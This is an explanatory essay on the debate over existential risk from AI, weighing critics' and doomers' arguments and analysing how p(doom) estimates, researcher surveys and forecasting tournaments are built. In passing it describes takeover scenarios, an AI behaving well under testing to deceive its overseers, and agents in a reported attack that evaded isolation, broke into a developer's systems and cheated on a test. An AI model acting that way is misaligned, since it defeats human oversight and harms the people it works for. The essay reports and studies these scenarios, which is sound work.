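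One of Pinker's objections is that doomers treat intelligence as a single quantity, with a scale running from animals through dull and clever people to a machine that knows everything. He thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that however well it reasons, it is limited by what it can learn from observation and experiment.

Alexander answered that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that he needs no more philosophical definition. He argued that if each generation is better than the last, some generation will be better than people. He compared Pinker's objection to a 2017 joke paper which argued that no machine could ever be larger than a human because some things are tall and others are wide, even though a cruise ship is larger than a human.

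Psychologists have found that an animal that does well at one mental task tends to do well at others, and something similar seems to hold for AI. Alexander cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80 percent of the variation in models' benchmark scores. He also cites Pinker's record as a reason to doubt him. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would stop making the silly mistakes of GPT-3, which could not work out how many trophies are on a table when someone adds one to two, but GPT-4 could. Pinker has since conceded that he underestimated language models, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese summary of his letter.

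Alexander is right that "more intelligent" means something, but his data are less useful for predicting what a very intelligent system could do. The 80 percent figure covers skills that have benchmarks, and developers would expect most of those scores to rise together when they train a model on more data with more computing power. We can infer little from it about skills without benchmarks, such as running a secret laboratory. A general factor also doesn't remove the need for experiments, which can take months. Pinker's remaining objection is therefore more about speed than possibility, since a system that has to wait for its experiments could still surpass people, but perhaps not overnight.

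A participant in Shapira's debate suggested that human intelligence may already be close to the maximum, like a ball polished almost as smooth as it can get. Alexander agrees that progress will level off eventually, but sees no reason why it should do so at the human level. That seems right, since the human brain had to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, accepts that machines will one day surpass people but denies that large language models will be the ones to do it. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours because they already understand how objects move, while a language model has mostly learned how words follow one another. LeCun wants to build systems that learn a model of the physical world instead.

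If he is right, superhuman AI could be further away than the companies think. But that delay would last only until somebody finds the better method, which he is looking for himself. It has also become harder to say what language models can't do, since the same basic technology now writes most of Anthropic's code. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport dismisses recursive self-improvement as a trope that futurists have used since the 1960s to avoid technical details. METR's measurements at Anthropic provide some of those details, although they show people working faster with AI's help, not AI improving itself.

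Yudkowsky and Soares's concern about superintelligence does not depend on when it arrives. They do not commit to a date, and a superintelligence in 2060 would worry them for the same reasons as one in 2028. A later date would mainly give people more time to prepare.

### Whether its goals will be the intended ones

Developers train an AI by adjusting an enormous set of numbers until its behavior scores well, rather than writing its goals in code. Nobody can interpret the resulting numbers. UnHerd's *What the tech giants aren’t telling us* (2025) relays Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with genetics. A biologist can find genes that correlate with height but can't tell from an embryo's DNA that the child will enjoy mathematics. An engineer looking for honesty in an AI is in much the same position.

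Many different goals can produce the same good behavior during training. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with evolution, which favored ancestors who sought out energy-rich food. Their descendants inherited a taste for sweet things, then invented sucralose, which satisfies that taste but provides almost no energy. A powerful AI might likewise satisfy whatever goals its training instilled in ways that no developer would have thought to forbid.

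Pinker thinks this argument confuses intelligence with a will to dominate. In his view, evolution gave primates a taste for status because it helped them have offspring, and no such process acts on software. He has mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". Andreessen goes further and calls the fear a category error, because an AI is not alive and so doesn't want anything.

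The usual reply is instrumental convergence, which one commenter on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* accused Pinker of overlooking. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computers and nobody able to switch you off, so a system could seek power without caring about power. Soares told Scripps News that escaped AIs would make the world unlivable for people if they had some goal that more computers would serve and no concern for people. The argument doesn't depend much on whether an AI "really" wants things, since an opponent should expect a chess program to play to win even though it has no feelings about winning.

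Instrumental convergence does not show that every system will seek power to a dangerous degree. An AI with a modest task and a short deadline may have nothing to gain from conquering anyone. Pinker also has a point about the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Today's models are trained on a great deal of human writing and can infer that someone who orders paperclips doesn't want that. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that an AI could infer what people want without being motivated to do it, just as sucralose's inventors knew that sugar provides energy but still made a sweetener that doesn't.

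Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope dispute the comparison with evolution in *AI is easy to control* (2023). Evolution could act on brains only indirectly, through genes, while developers can adjust every connection in a network, run it thousands of times in invented situations and erase it if they dislike the outcome. That is a real advantage, but how much it helps depends on whether developers can recognize a bad goal. LeCun would avoid the problem by having engineers write objectives and guardrails directly into future systems. But nobody has yet written "do not harm people" in a form that prevents a cleverer system from satisfying it in some unwelcome way.

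Both sides cite the July attack on Hugging Face as evidence. Singal writes that OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a way to coordinate and also broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it. *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) replies that the systems were under human control all along and that careless handlers had encouraged them.

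The columnist may be right about the handlers, but that hardly contradicts Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect unintended goals to come from developers who fail to see what they are encouraging. On the other hand, the agents were trying to cheat on a test, as Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* puts it, and that is fairly close to OpenAI's request that they do well on it. The attack is good evidence that developers can't yet restrict capable agents to the intended methods, but much weaker evidence that an AI would hold a lasting goal of its own.

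### Whether it could defeat human resistance

Yudkowsky and Soares compare people facing a superintelligence to chimpanzees facing people. A chimpanzee can easily beat an unarmed human to death, but chimpanzees survive only where humans let them. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the AI would win without claiming to know how, just as a beginner can predict losing to a chess champion without knowing which moves the champion will play.

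Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, calls this sort of appeal to an unfathomable intelligence "handwaving". He told Scripps News that making a virus is like building a Lego model without instructions, except that the temperature and the order of assembly also have to be right, or it collapses. If design were the hard part, new drugs would be easy to make. Similarly, blueprints for chemical weapons are on the internet, but attacks are rare because governments control the supply chains and police the people who try to get around them.

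Nuclear weapons would be hard for an AI to reach. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, points out that the facilities have no connection to the public internet, and that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear program, had to arrive on a USB drive. But somebody did plug in the drive, so isolation from the internet is not a complete defense. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project expects a superintelligence to get past physical barriers the same way, by tricking people into doing the work, and scientists already ask AI which experiments to run.

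Specialists in weapons tend to find the AI researchers naive. Herbert Lin of Stanford says that very few of them know anything about nuclear weapons, and Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* extends the complaint to every field that might produce an extinction event. Michael Vermeer and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. They could not rule out extinction by any of them, but found that anyone attempting it would face significant constraints, even with human help. The specialists know these obstacles better than anyone, but they can't know from experience how an opponent far more capable than any past terrorist or army would deal with them.

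Readers of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, disagree about whether an AI could design a microbe that overruns the world. One doubts it because viruses have had over a hundred million years to evolve that ability. Another replies that large animals would have benefited from machine guns for just as long, yet none made even a decent spear before humans did. Invasive species also suggest that evolution leaves many niches unfilled. The long history of life doesn't prove that such a microbe is impossible, but neither reader has shown that one is possible.

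In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that a superintelligence that killed everyone would soon stop running, because AI depends on people for electricity, chips, cables and repairs. They expect it to protect humanity as people ought to protect the plants that make their oxygen. They concede that this argument would change if machines ran everything from the mines to the chip factories, but say that robotics develops slowly and people could intervene at each step.

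*AI 2027* describes how an AI that depends on people could still kill them later. In the passage Pinker (2026) quotes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the AI first spends months filling the prairies with factories and solar panels. It releases biological weapons only when people have become an impediment, and drones then hunt down the survivors. Dependence on people gives an AI a reason to wait, but no reason to spare them once it can manage without them. So the critics and the doomers more or less agree that the worst danger would come after extensive automation. They disagree about whether anyone would halt that automation in time if it were profitable.

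In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI "normal", meaning a tool about as important as electricity or the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They think doomers focus on intelligence when the danger comes from power, the ability to change the world. Intelligence is only one source of power, and they argue that people can withhold the others. People can limit what a system has access to, monitor it, install automatic cut-offs and use other AI tools for defense.

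This is a good description of what a careful society would do. It is less clear that companies would do it, because an AI that can act without permission is more useful than one that must keep asking. The economics writer Noah Smith argued in 2023 that language models could do little harm on their own because they could only talk. Three years later, agents write software and attack companies. In Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, Smith says he is now much more worried about a catastrophe that kills people.

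The physical obstacles to killing everyone make extinction in the next few years look improbable. Marcus (2026) agrees in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, though he accepts that AI poses many other dangers. The physical obstacles matter less over several decades, and less still for existential catastrophes in which people survive. An AI would have to reach people on submarines and remote islands to kill everyone, but it might only need to run the economy and the armed forces to take permanent control.

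### Whether there will be a second try

Engineers normally make things safe by watching them fail and fixing the faults. Yudkowsky and Soares think this works only while an AI is too weak to take over. They argue that a serious fault in a stronger AI would be final, so methods developed on weaker systems would have to work the first time. They compare the task to launching a space probe, which nobody can retrieve for repairs.

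LeCun compares AI to jet engines, which nobody could have made safe before they existed, but which became extremely reliable as engineers built and improved them. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly expect companies to give an AI important work only after it has done well at less important work. An AI that took every order as literally as the paperclip maximizer does would fail at that earlier work, so companies would never let it run a factory.

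That safeguard works on a system that is merely incompetent, but much less well on one that can tell when people are testing it and, unlike a jet engine, behave better during the test. In *AI 2027*, the AI behaves so well that "it looks like alignment was solved", and the world enjoys cures for most diseases before humans go extinct. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this sort of deception as an engineering problem that researchers can study. Researchers do study it, but a test for deception is hard to trust if the system may be deceiving the tester.

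Much depends on how many serious but survivable failures happen before a final one. If takeoff lasts ten years and involves many competing systems, some of them will probably attempt something dangerous and fail, and people will learn from it. If it lasts a week, people may get no warning that they understand. The Hugging Face attack was a useful failure of this kind because it frightened many people and injured nobody, though it is less reassuring that OpenAI wasn't the one to discover it.

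### A newcomer's assessment

Timothy Gowers, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 1998, published his thoughts on the question in October 2026. His fellow medalist Jacob Tsimerman had just given up mathematical research for AI safety and asked him to advise a new institute. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) admits that climate change had been his "anxiety of choice" and that he had avoided the subject of AI risk, partly because he feared he would believe the arguments and then have to do something about them.

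Gowers sorts the dispute into layers, with the objections that occur to everyone at the bottom, then the standard replies, then the replies to those. He places his own earlier objections at the bottom. In January 2025 he spent three hours recording a conversation with Yudkowsky in which he argued that an AI could not want to kill us because it would first need to have wants. Nobody released the recording, and he suspects this was because he had offered Yudkowsky nothing new.

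He takes neither side. He found Yudkowsky and Soares's book better than he had expected, but says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position. He argues for taking the question seriously because lowering the probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save more than eight million lives in expectation. He joined the institute's advisory panel for that reason, without having decided how worried to be.

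Critics have good objections to each of the four premises. The replies weaken most of these objections but don't show that catastrophe is likely. Yudkowsky and Soares need all four premises to be nearly certain, and the evidence doesn't support their confidence or LeCun's.

### Kinds of optimist and kinds of doomer

Even if everyone agreed on the premises, they would still disagree about what to do. The labels "doomer" and "optimist" cover at least five positions, and the evidence that should change someone's mind differs from one position to the next.

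| Position | Who holds it | What should change their minds |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is tiny | LeCun, Andreessen | AI systems that persistently pursue harmful goals |
| The danger is real, but people can reduce it | Amodei | Safety research that stops making progress |
| The danger is high, but worth accepting | Some people who want to race | A safer way to get the same gains, or a treaty that binds rivals |
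| Wait until it is safe | Yudkowsky and Soares, Lifland | Good evidence of safety |
| Never build it | Opponents of any superintelligence | Perhaps nothing about safety |

LeCun and Andreessen are on the same side for different reasons. LeCun takes the problem of goals seriously enough to propose a design to solve it, while Andreessen denies that there is a problem. Newspapers usually group Narayanan and Kapoor with them, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't belong in the table because they refuse to put a number on the danger. They explain why in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology.

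Shapira (2026) lists several reasons why people who think the danger is high still want to race. Some say that China will build superintelligence regardless, or that researchers would learn nothing during a pause, so they see no value in delay. Some expect nuclear war or falling birth rates to end humanity, so they think the risk of extinction is high even without AI. Some expect to die soon themselves and will accept the danger for any chance of a cure. A few think that an AI that replaced humanity would be a worthy successor, so they dispute whether that outcome would be a catastrophe. An agreement with China would address the first group's objection but not the last group's.

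The case for slowing down depends on how the extra time would be used. One commenter on *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* says that most people who want to buy time want it for technical research, because technical progress accumulates. The commenter now doubts that even a hundred years of research would be enough, and puts more hope in making people more intelligent. For almost everyone alive today, a delay that long would amount to a permanent halt.

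A permanent halt needs a different argument. Its supporters must think that the extinction risk *p* will never fall below the acceptable level *p\**, or that people should not hand the future to machines even if everything goes to plan. No safety test would satisfy someone who holds the second view.

### Hard cases for the labels

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 2 percent chance that AI will kill everyone, and wants all work on superintelligence to stop. Her estimate of the danger is closer to the optimists'. But a 2 percent chance of killing 8.3 billion people means 166 million expected deaths, about twice the toll of the Second World War, and she may think that no benefit justifies imposing that risk on people who never agreed to it. Yudkowsky and Soares would support her. They write in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone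 Dies*, that even a 5 percent chance would be far more than enough to justify shutting down the field.

Others hold positions close to hers. *AI might kill everyone*, a post by Matthew on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the chance of doom at only a few percent and still urges readers to donate money or change careers, though not to stop AI. *Not AI doom* (2026), a column in the Cyprus Mail, says the risk of extinction is probably vanishingly small but supports a slowdown because AI could cause plenty of smaller catastrophes.

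A man might put the risk of extinction at 20 percent and still want his country to hurry, because he expects that a rival government would otherwise build superintelligence first, at a risk of 40 percent. His estimate would make him a doomer, but he would vote with the accelerationists. Showing him that the rival would agree to stop could change his vote without changing his estimate of the danger.

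Michael Vassar, a former president of the organization that became Yudkowsky's institute, puts the risk in the tens of percent by 2050 and calls the people trying to pause AI "bad people", according to Shapira's *Michael Vassar Says Rationalists Are DOOMING the World*. Alexander puts it at 20 percent or more and wants an international agreement to slow down, so a survey of p(doom) alone might classify the two as allies.

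Noah Smith expects AI to run civilization one day and to look after a humanity that no longer matters much. He finds this a little sad but not frightening. Permanent disempowerment counts as an existential catastrophe, so the future he is hopeful about is one. Two people could therefore agree on everything that will happen and still report very different values of p(doom), because only one of them counts that future as doom.

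Some critics think extinction unlikely but are clearly not optimists about AI, so the division into doomers and optimists leaves them out altogether. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) recalls Aaronson's surprise on learning that the AI ethics and AI safety communities "despise each other". Researchers in AI ethics study present harms such as biased decisions and surveillance, and many of them think that talk of superintelligence flatters the companies that promise to build it. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* makes the same complaint about both boosters and doomers, since both proclaim how powerful the technology is.

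Doomers with a high *p* also disagree among themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish those who think the world can't prevent a catastrophe from those who think it can but won't. The first group might as well enjoy the time left, while the second has every reason to campaign. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz says in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that people's appetite for risk explains only part of why some play the danger up and others play it down. She suspects that their sense of history also matters, as does whether they believe what they say.

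The labels "doomer" and "optimist" don't reliably indicate how much danger a person sees. Amodei counts as an optimist although he puts the risk at 25 percent, while Alexander can be called a doomer for putting it at 20 percent. The labels also leave out how much risk a person would accept in exchange for the benefits, what they think a delay would achieve, and which outcomes they count as doom.

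## What a stated probability of doom measures

People with the same beliefs about AI can give very different values of p(doom), even though a number should be more informative than a label such as "doomer". The value depends on how they define doom and what deadline they set, and it also depends heavily on what they assume everyone else will do.

### One belief, many numbers

Eva is an invented forecaster with settled views. She thinks superintelligence has a 40 percent chance of arriving within ten years and a 90 percent chance within a century. If it arrives and nobody takes more precautions than today, she puts the chance that people permanently lose control of it at 40 percent. She expects governments and companies to take more precautions, which would halve that to 20 percent. If people lose control, she thinks there is a 25 percent chance that everyone dies. To keep the arithmetic simple,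 we assume that loss of control or extinction, if it happened, would come soon after superintelligence arrived.

| Question | Eva's answer |
|---|---|
| If superintelligence arrives and nobody takes extra precautions, will people lose control of it? | 40% |
| Will people lose control within a century, if nobody takes extra precautions? | 36% |
| Will people lose control within a century? | 18% |
| Will AI kill everyone within a century? | 4.5% |
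| Will AI kill everyone within ten years? | 2% |

A newspaper could report any of these figures as Eva's p(doom). She might also learn that forecasters she respects put the last figure at 0.4 percent. If she trusts them as much as herself, she could average the two and report 1.2 percent. Forecasters call her own 2 percent an inside view and the 1.2 percent an all-things-considered view, and she could honestly report either.

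Real estimates differ in all these ways. Ryan Greenblatt guesses that about a quarter of AI takeovers would lead to literal extinction within 300 years. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one forecaster put doom at 20 to 30 percent but literal extinction below 5 percent. This surprised another participant, who had assumed the two were the same.

Stated probabilities of doom often lack a deadline. *Stop talking about p(doom)* mentions that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses the term for the chance that AI ever kills us, and that others apply it to nuclear war or climate change. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50 percent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if nobody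 regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. Readers can't tell from those two figures alone which man is more worried.

The threshold for a catastrophe can also be fairly low. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks for the paper. They estimated that 18 of the risks each had a more than 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if the world carried on as usual. When they assumed practical precautions instead, five risks were above 10 percent.

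Few people say which precautions their estimates assume. A reader of the commentator Richard Hanania's newsletter points out that some low forecasts must include the chance that governments will ban or curb AI. Such a forecast is a poor reason not to regulate, because the chance of regulation is part of what makes it low.

However, it is hard to leave precautions out of the estimate. A reader of AI as Normal Technology compares AI with an asteroid. If we were sure to deflect any asteroid heading for Earth, the chance of an impact would be about zero, but we would still need to deflect it. We can ask what would happen if people did nothing about asteroids, but if people did nothing about AI there would be no AI, and companies try to make it controllable anyway because customers want products that follow instructions. The reader goes too far in concluding that probabilities are useless here,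 since a forecaster can always name a policy and estimate the risk under it, but people who quote a p(doom) seldom do.

### A number built from eleven claims

Some people try to improve on a guess by estimating each part of the argument separately. In 2025 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum took 11 claims that Liron Shapira had collected, such as "AGI isn't coming soon" and "Unaligned ASI [artificial superintelligence] will spare us". Anyone who rejects doom has to accept at least one of them. The contributor gave each claim a probability, in one case 80 percent "based on nothing but vibes", and combined them into a chance of doom of about 37.5 percent.

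The writer thought this was far too high and suspected bias. So they multiplied it by 0.75 because earlier prophecies of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events) saw little danger, and by 0.6 because AI developers and government officials seemed calm:

37.5% × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 3.38%

These corrections affected the result much more than the 11 claims did. Together they cut any starting probability by 91 percent, so even someone certain of doom would have ended up at 9 percent, as a commenter more or less pointed out. The writer also called the corrections Bayes factors but mistakenly multiplied the probability by them, when a Bayes factor multiplies the odds. A probability of 37.5 percent is odds of 0.6 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.09 gives 0.054 to 1, or a probability of about 5.1 percent.

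In 2026 the writer tried again. Their inside view had risen slightly, to 42.22 percent. They dropped the correction for failed prophecies, partly because most of those had come from cranks and zealots, and the one for calm insiders, who might have missed the danger or been afraid to mention it. They kept the superforecasters but now took a weighted average, with 60 percent of the weight on the superforecasters' 0.88 percent:

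0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

The published estimate had grown fivefold, although the writer had hardly changed their mind about the 11 claims. With the old corrections, the estimate would have been 3.8 percent. An 80 percent weight on the superforecasters would have given about 9 percent. Keeping the 60 percent weight but averaging the logarithms of the odds, another common way to combine forecasts, would have given about 5 percent. The writer admits that the weight is largely arbitrary. The superforecasters had also answered a different question, about AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050.

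Multiplying single numbers also hides how unsure a person is about each premise. Suppose an argument has two independent premises, and you can't tell whether each one's probability is 10 percent or 90 percent. Multiplying the averages, 50 percent each, gives 25 percent for the conclusion. But the four possible combinations give 81, 9, 9 and 1 percent, so the probability is below 10 percent in three cases out of four. Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that averages mislead for this reason. He puts the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6 percent, and thinks we more likely than not live in a world where it is below 3 percent.

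Humanity can take this gamble only once, but the average is still the right number to compare with the break-even probability *p\**, because we might be in the 81 percent case. The spread matters more for the value of delay. If a few years of research could reveal which of the four cases is real, waiting would be well worth it.

### What researchers answer

The longest-running surveys come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which questions people who publish in leading AI journals and conferences. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. In both 2016 and 2022, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, with human extinction as the example. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* adds that a similar survey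 by other researchers got 2 percent.

The 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), asked more precisely about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was again 5 percent, and the mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave very high figures. AI Impacts asked other respondents different versions of the question. A version limited to the next 100 years had a mean of 14.4 percent. Most versions had a median of 5 percent, but AI Impacts acknowledges in its *FAQ* that one had a median of 10 percent. That version asked about people failing to control advanced AI, which is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster, so its median should have been lower than the others.

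AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, reports that the median on the general question doubled from 5 to 10 percent, while the mean rose only to 18.3 percent. The doubling probably exaggerates the change in opinion, because people like round numbers and a small change can move many of them from 5 to 10.

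According to figures Hanania cites, a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1 percent or less and a quarter put it at 25 percent or more. He observes that outsiders can usually trust experts who agree, but these experts disagree. The median is a poor substitute for agreement, because a policy suited to a 10 percent risk would seem far too lax to the quarter with the highest estimates and far too strict to the quarter with the lowest.

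The same survey shows how much wording can matter. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The forecast for when every occupation could be automated didn't reach 50 percent until 2098. The two events sound nearly identical, and AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap, which was 69 years in 2023. If wording can shift a forecast by half a century, differences of a few percentage points in p(doom) are not worth arguing about.

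AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers to take its survey, and about 10 percent replied. People who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond, or people who find the subject silly may have been. In 2023 AI Impacts found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but this doesn't show how worried the people who didn't reply were. Employees of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts finds researchers to invite. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of this kind may also attract researchers who are optimistic about what AI can do, which could raise the estimates of both its benefits and its dangers.

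A high number also doesn't mean that someone thinks much about extinction. Portfolio cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern in a free-text answer. In AI Impacts' survey, 83 percent rated the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 percent for a powerful AI with the wrong goals.

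AI Impacts also asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make researchers most optimistic. In December 2024, 34 percent chose faster, 29 percent the current pace and 34 percent slower. Support for a much slower pace had grown from 5 percent to 9 percent. At least half of the researchers gave doom a probability of 10 percent or more, but only a third wanted AI to slow down, so some must have seen a substantial danger and still preferred the current pace or a faster one. The results don't show whether they would accept the risk or doubted that a slowdown would reduce it.

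That survey was done before AI agents began attacking companies. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer one, in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier development. Opinion has probably moved, but the two surveys can't show by how much, because the newer one asked about frontier development and the earlier one about AI in general.

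### Asking people who already worry

In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields, surveyed the people who planned to attend. Among the 59 who let the organizers publish their answers, the median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. These respondents probably know more about the risk than most people, but many of them probably chose their field because they were already worried about it.

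People without expertise can also give high probabilities. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that gave an audience a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' 2023 question. Before the event began, the average answer was 50.5 percent, about three times the average among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject. The survey also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, which may have led people to imagine AI developing without any new safeguards.

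Interviews have the same problem. In the autumn of 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research published conversations with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, several of whom spoke openly about extinction. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found them through its own contacts and that a disproportionate number worked on safety, both of which Palisade admits. The interviews help explain why some insiders are afraid, but they can't be used to estimate how many are.

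### What forecasters answer

Organizers of forecasting tournaments try to improve on surveys by recruiting people with good forecasting records and giving them time to think. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and a group of specialists spent months trying to change one another's minds. The median superforecaster's final estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 was 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert's was 3 percent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more, and another quarter said 0.25 percent or less. Few people changed their minds, although the organizers paid participants for persuading others.

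The tournament's estimates also depended on the definition of doom. The Irish Times reports that its estimate for an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity was 2.1 percent, more than five times the superforecasters' figure for extinction. The newspaper compares both figures with a 2023 estimate by nine other forecasters of a 30.5 percent chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200. That estimate covers an extra century and allows for survivors, but these differences seem too small to explain such a large gap.

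In April and May 2023 the institute brought together forecasters who were skeptical of the danger and others who were worried about it. The skeptics still put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 0.12 percent after hearing the other side's best arguments. Many of the disagreements reflected broad differences in worldview that had little to do with AI.

The 0.12 percent comes from forecasters whom the institute picked because they were skeptical. The institute defined the catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. An AI that seized permanent control and kept 20 million prosperous people alive would not have counted. So it is wrong to quote the figure, as people sometimes do, as the superforecasters' verdict on doom.

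When the institute surveyed superforecasters in May and June 2026, their median estimate of the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity was 0.1 percent by 2030, 0.88 percent by 2050 and 2.4 percent by 2100. The last figure is very close to the tournament's 2.1 percent, although AI had advanced enormously in between. Superforecasters had not expected that progress. They had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July of that year. A forecast of disaster that barely changes after such a surprise probably depends more on a general belief that disasters are rare than on what AI can do. That belief has a good record, but the record comes entirely from a world without superintelligence.

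AI systems now make forecasts as well. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Philip Tetlock in which AI forecasters estimate the chances of AI causing disasters of various sizes. The smallest kills a thousand people or costs a billion pounds, and the largest kills a tenth of the world's population. The forecasters put the chance of the largest at less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5 percent.

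Forecasts of smaller disasters are useful because some of those disasters may happen soon enough to test the forecasters. If AI kills a thousand people more often than they predicted, we should put less trust in their forecasts of disasters that kill a billion. A run of good forecasts would be less informative. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal explains that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably imply a very low chance of extinction. But that trend would describe today's AI, and people are afraid of later systems.

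*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' question. Their training data presumably included much of what people have written about p(doom), including the earlier surveys, so their 10 percent estimate should not count as an independent opinion.

### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore all of these estimates because, they argue, nobody has a sound way to arrive at a probability of extinction from AI. They reissued their 2024 essay on the subject in the autumn of 2026 because they thought p(doom) had gained influence over policy without becoming any more rigorous. They don't oppose forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

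An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but there are no earlier superintelligences to count. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid without having seen one hit the Earth, because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and governments will develop. A stated probability of doom therefore rests on personal judgment, which we usually trust only if the person has judged similar questions well before.

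Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good forecasting record would prove little about someone's estimate of extinction risk. Suppose two forecasters both know the true probability of every event, but one always states it and the other never goes below 1 percent. Showing that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. So no record could show whether someone's 1 percent should have been one in a million.

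This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a 1 percent estimate, but less so for larger estimates. If a forecaster gave each of 20 unrelated events a 20 percent chance and none happened, we would have good reason to suspect exaggeration, because there would be only about a 1 percent chance of that result if the estimates were right. A track record can therefore show that a forecaster exaggerates moderate risks in general, but not whether they exaggerate the risk of extinction from AI.

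The essay also gives several reasons to expect these estimates to be too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. In parts of the safety community, a high p(doom) signals commitment to the cause. Some scoring rules impose an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then occurs, so unsure forecasters have an incentive to guess high. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom.

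They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the danger is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they say are likely to increase existential risk. A reader asked how they could know that, given the rest of the essay. The question is fair, because anyone who says a policy increases the risk is comparing two probabilities of existential catastrophe.

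The general reply is that anyone deciding under uncertainty relies on a probability, stated or not. Take a government that would stop the development of superintelligence if it thought the chance of catastrophe exceeded 5 percent. If it lets development continue, it is acting as though the chance is lower, even if it never writes down a number. Stating the number at least lets other people criticize it. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a response to the essay by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that stated probabilities make it possible to track who predicts AI progress well.

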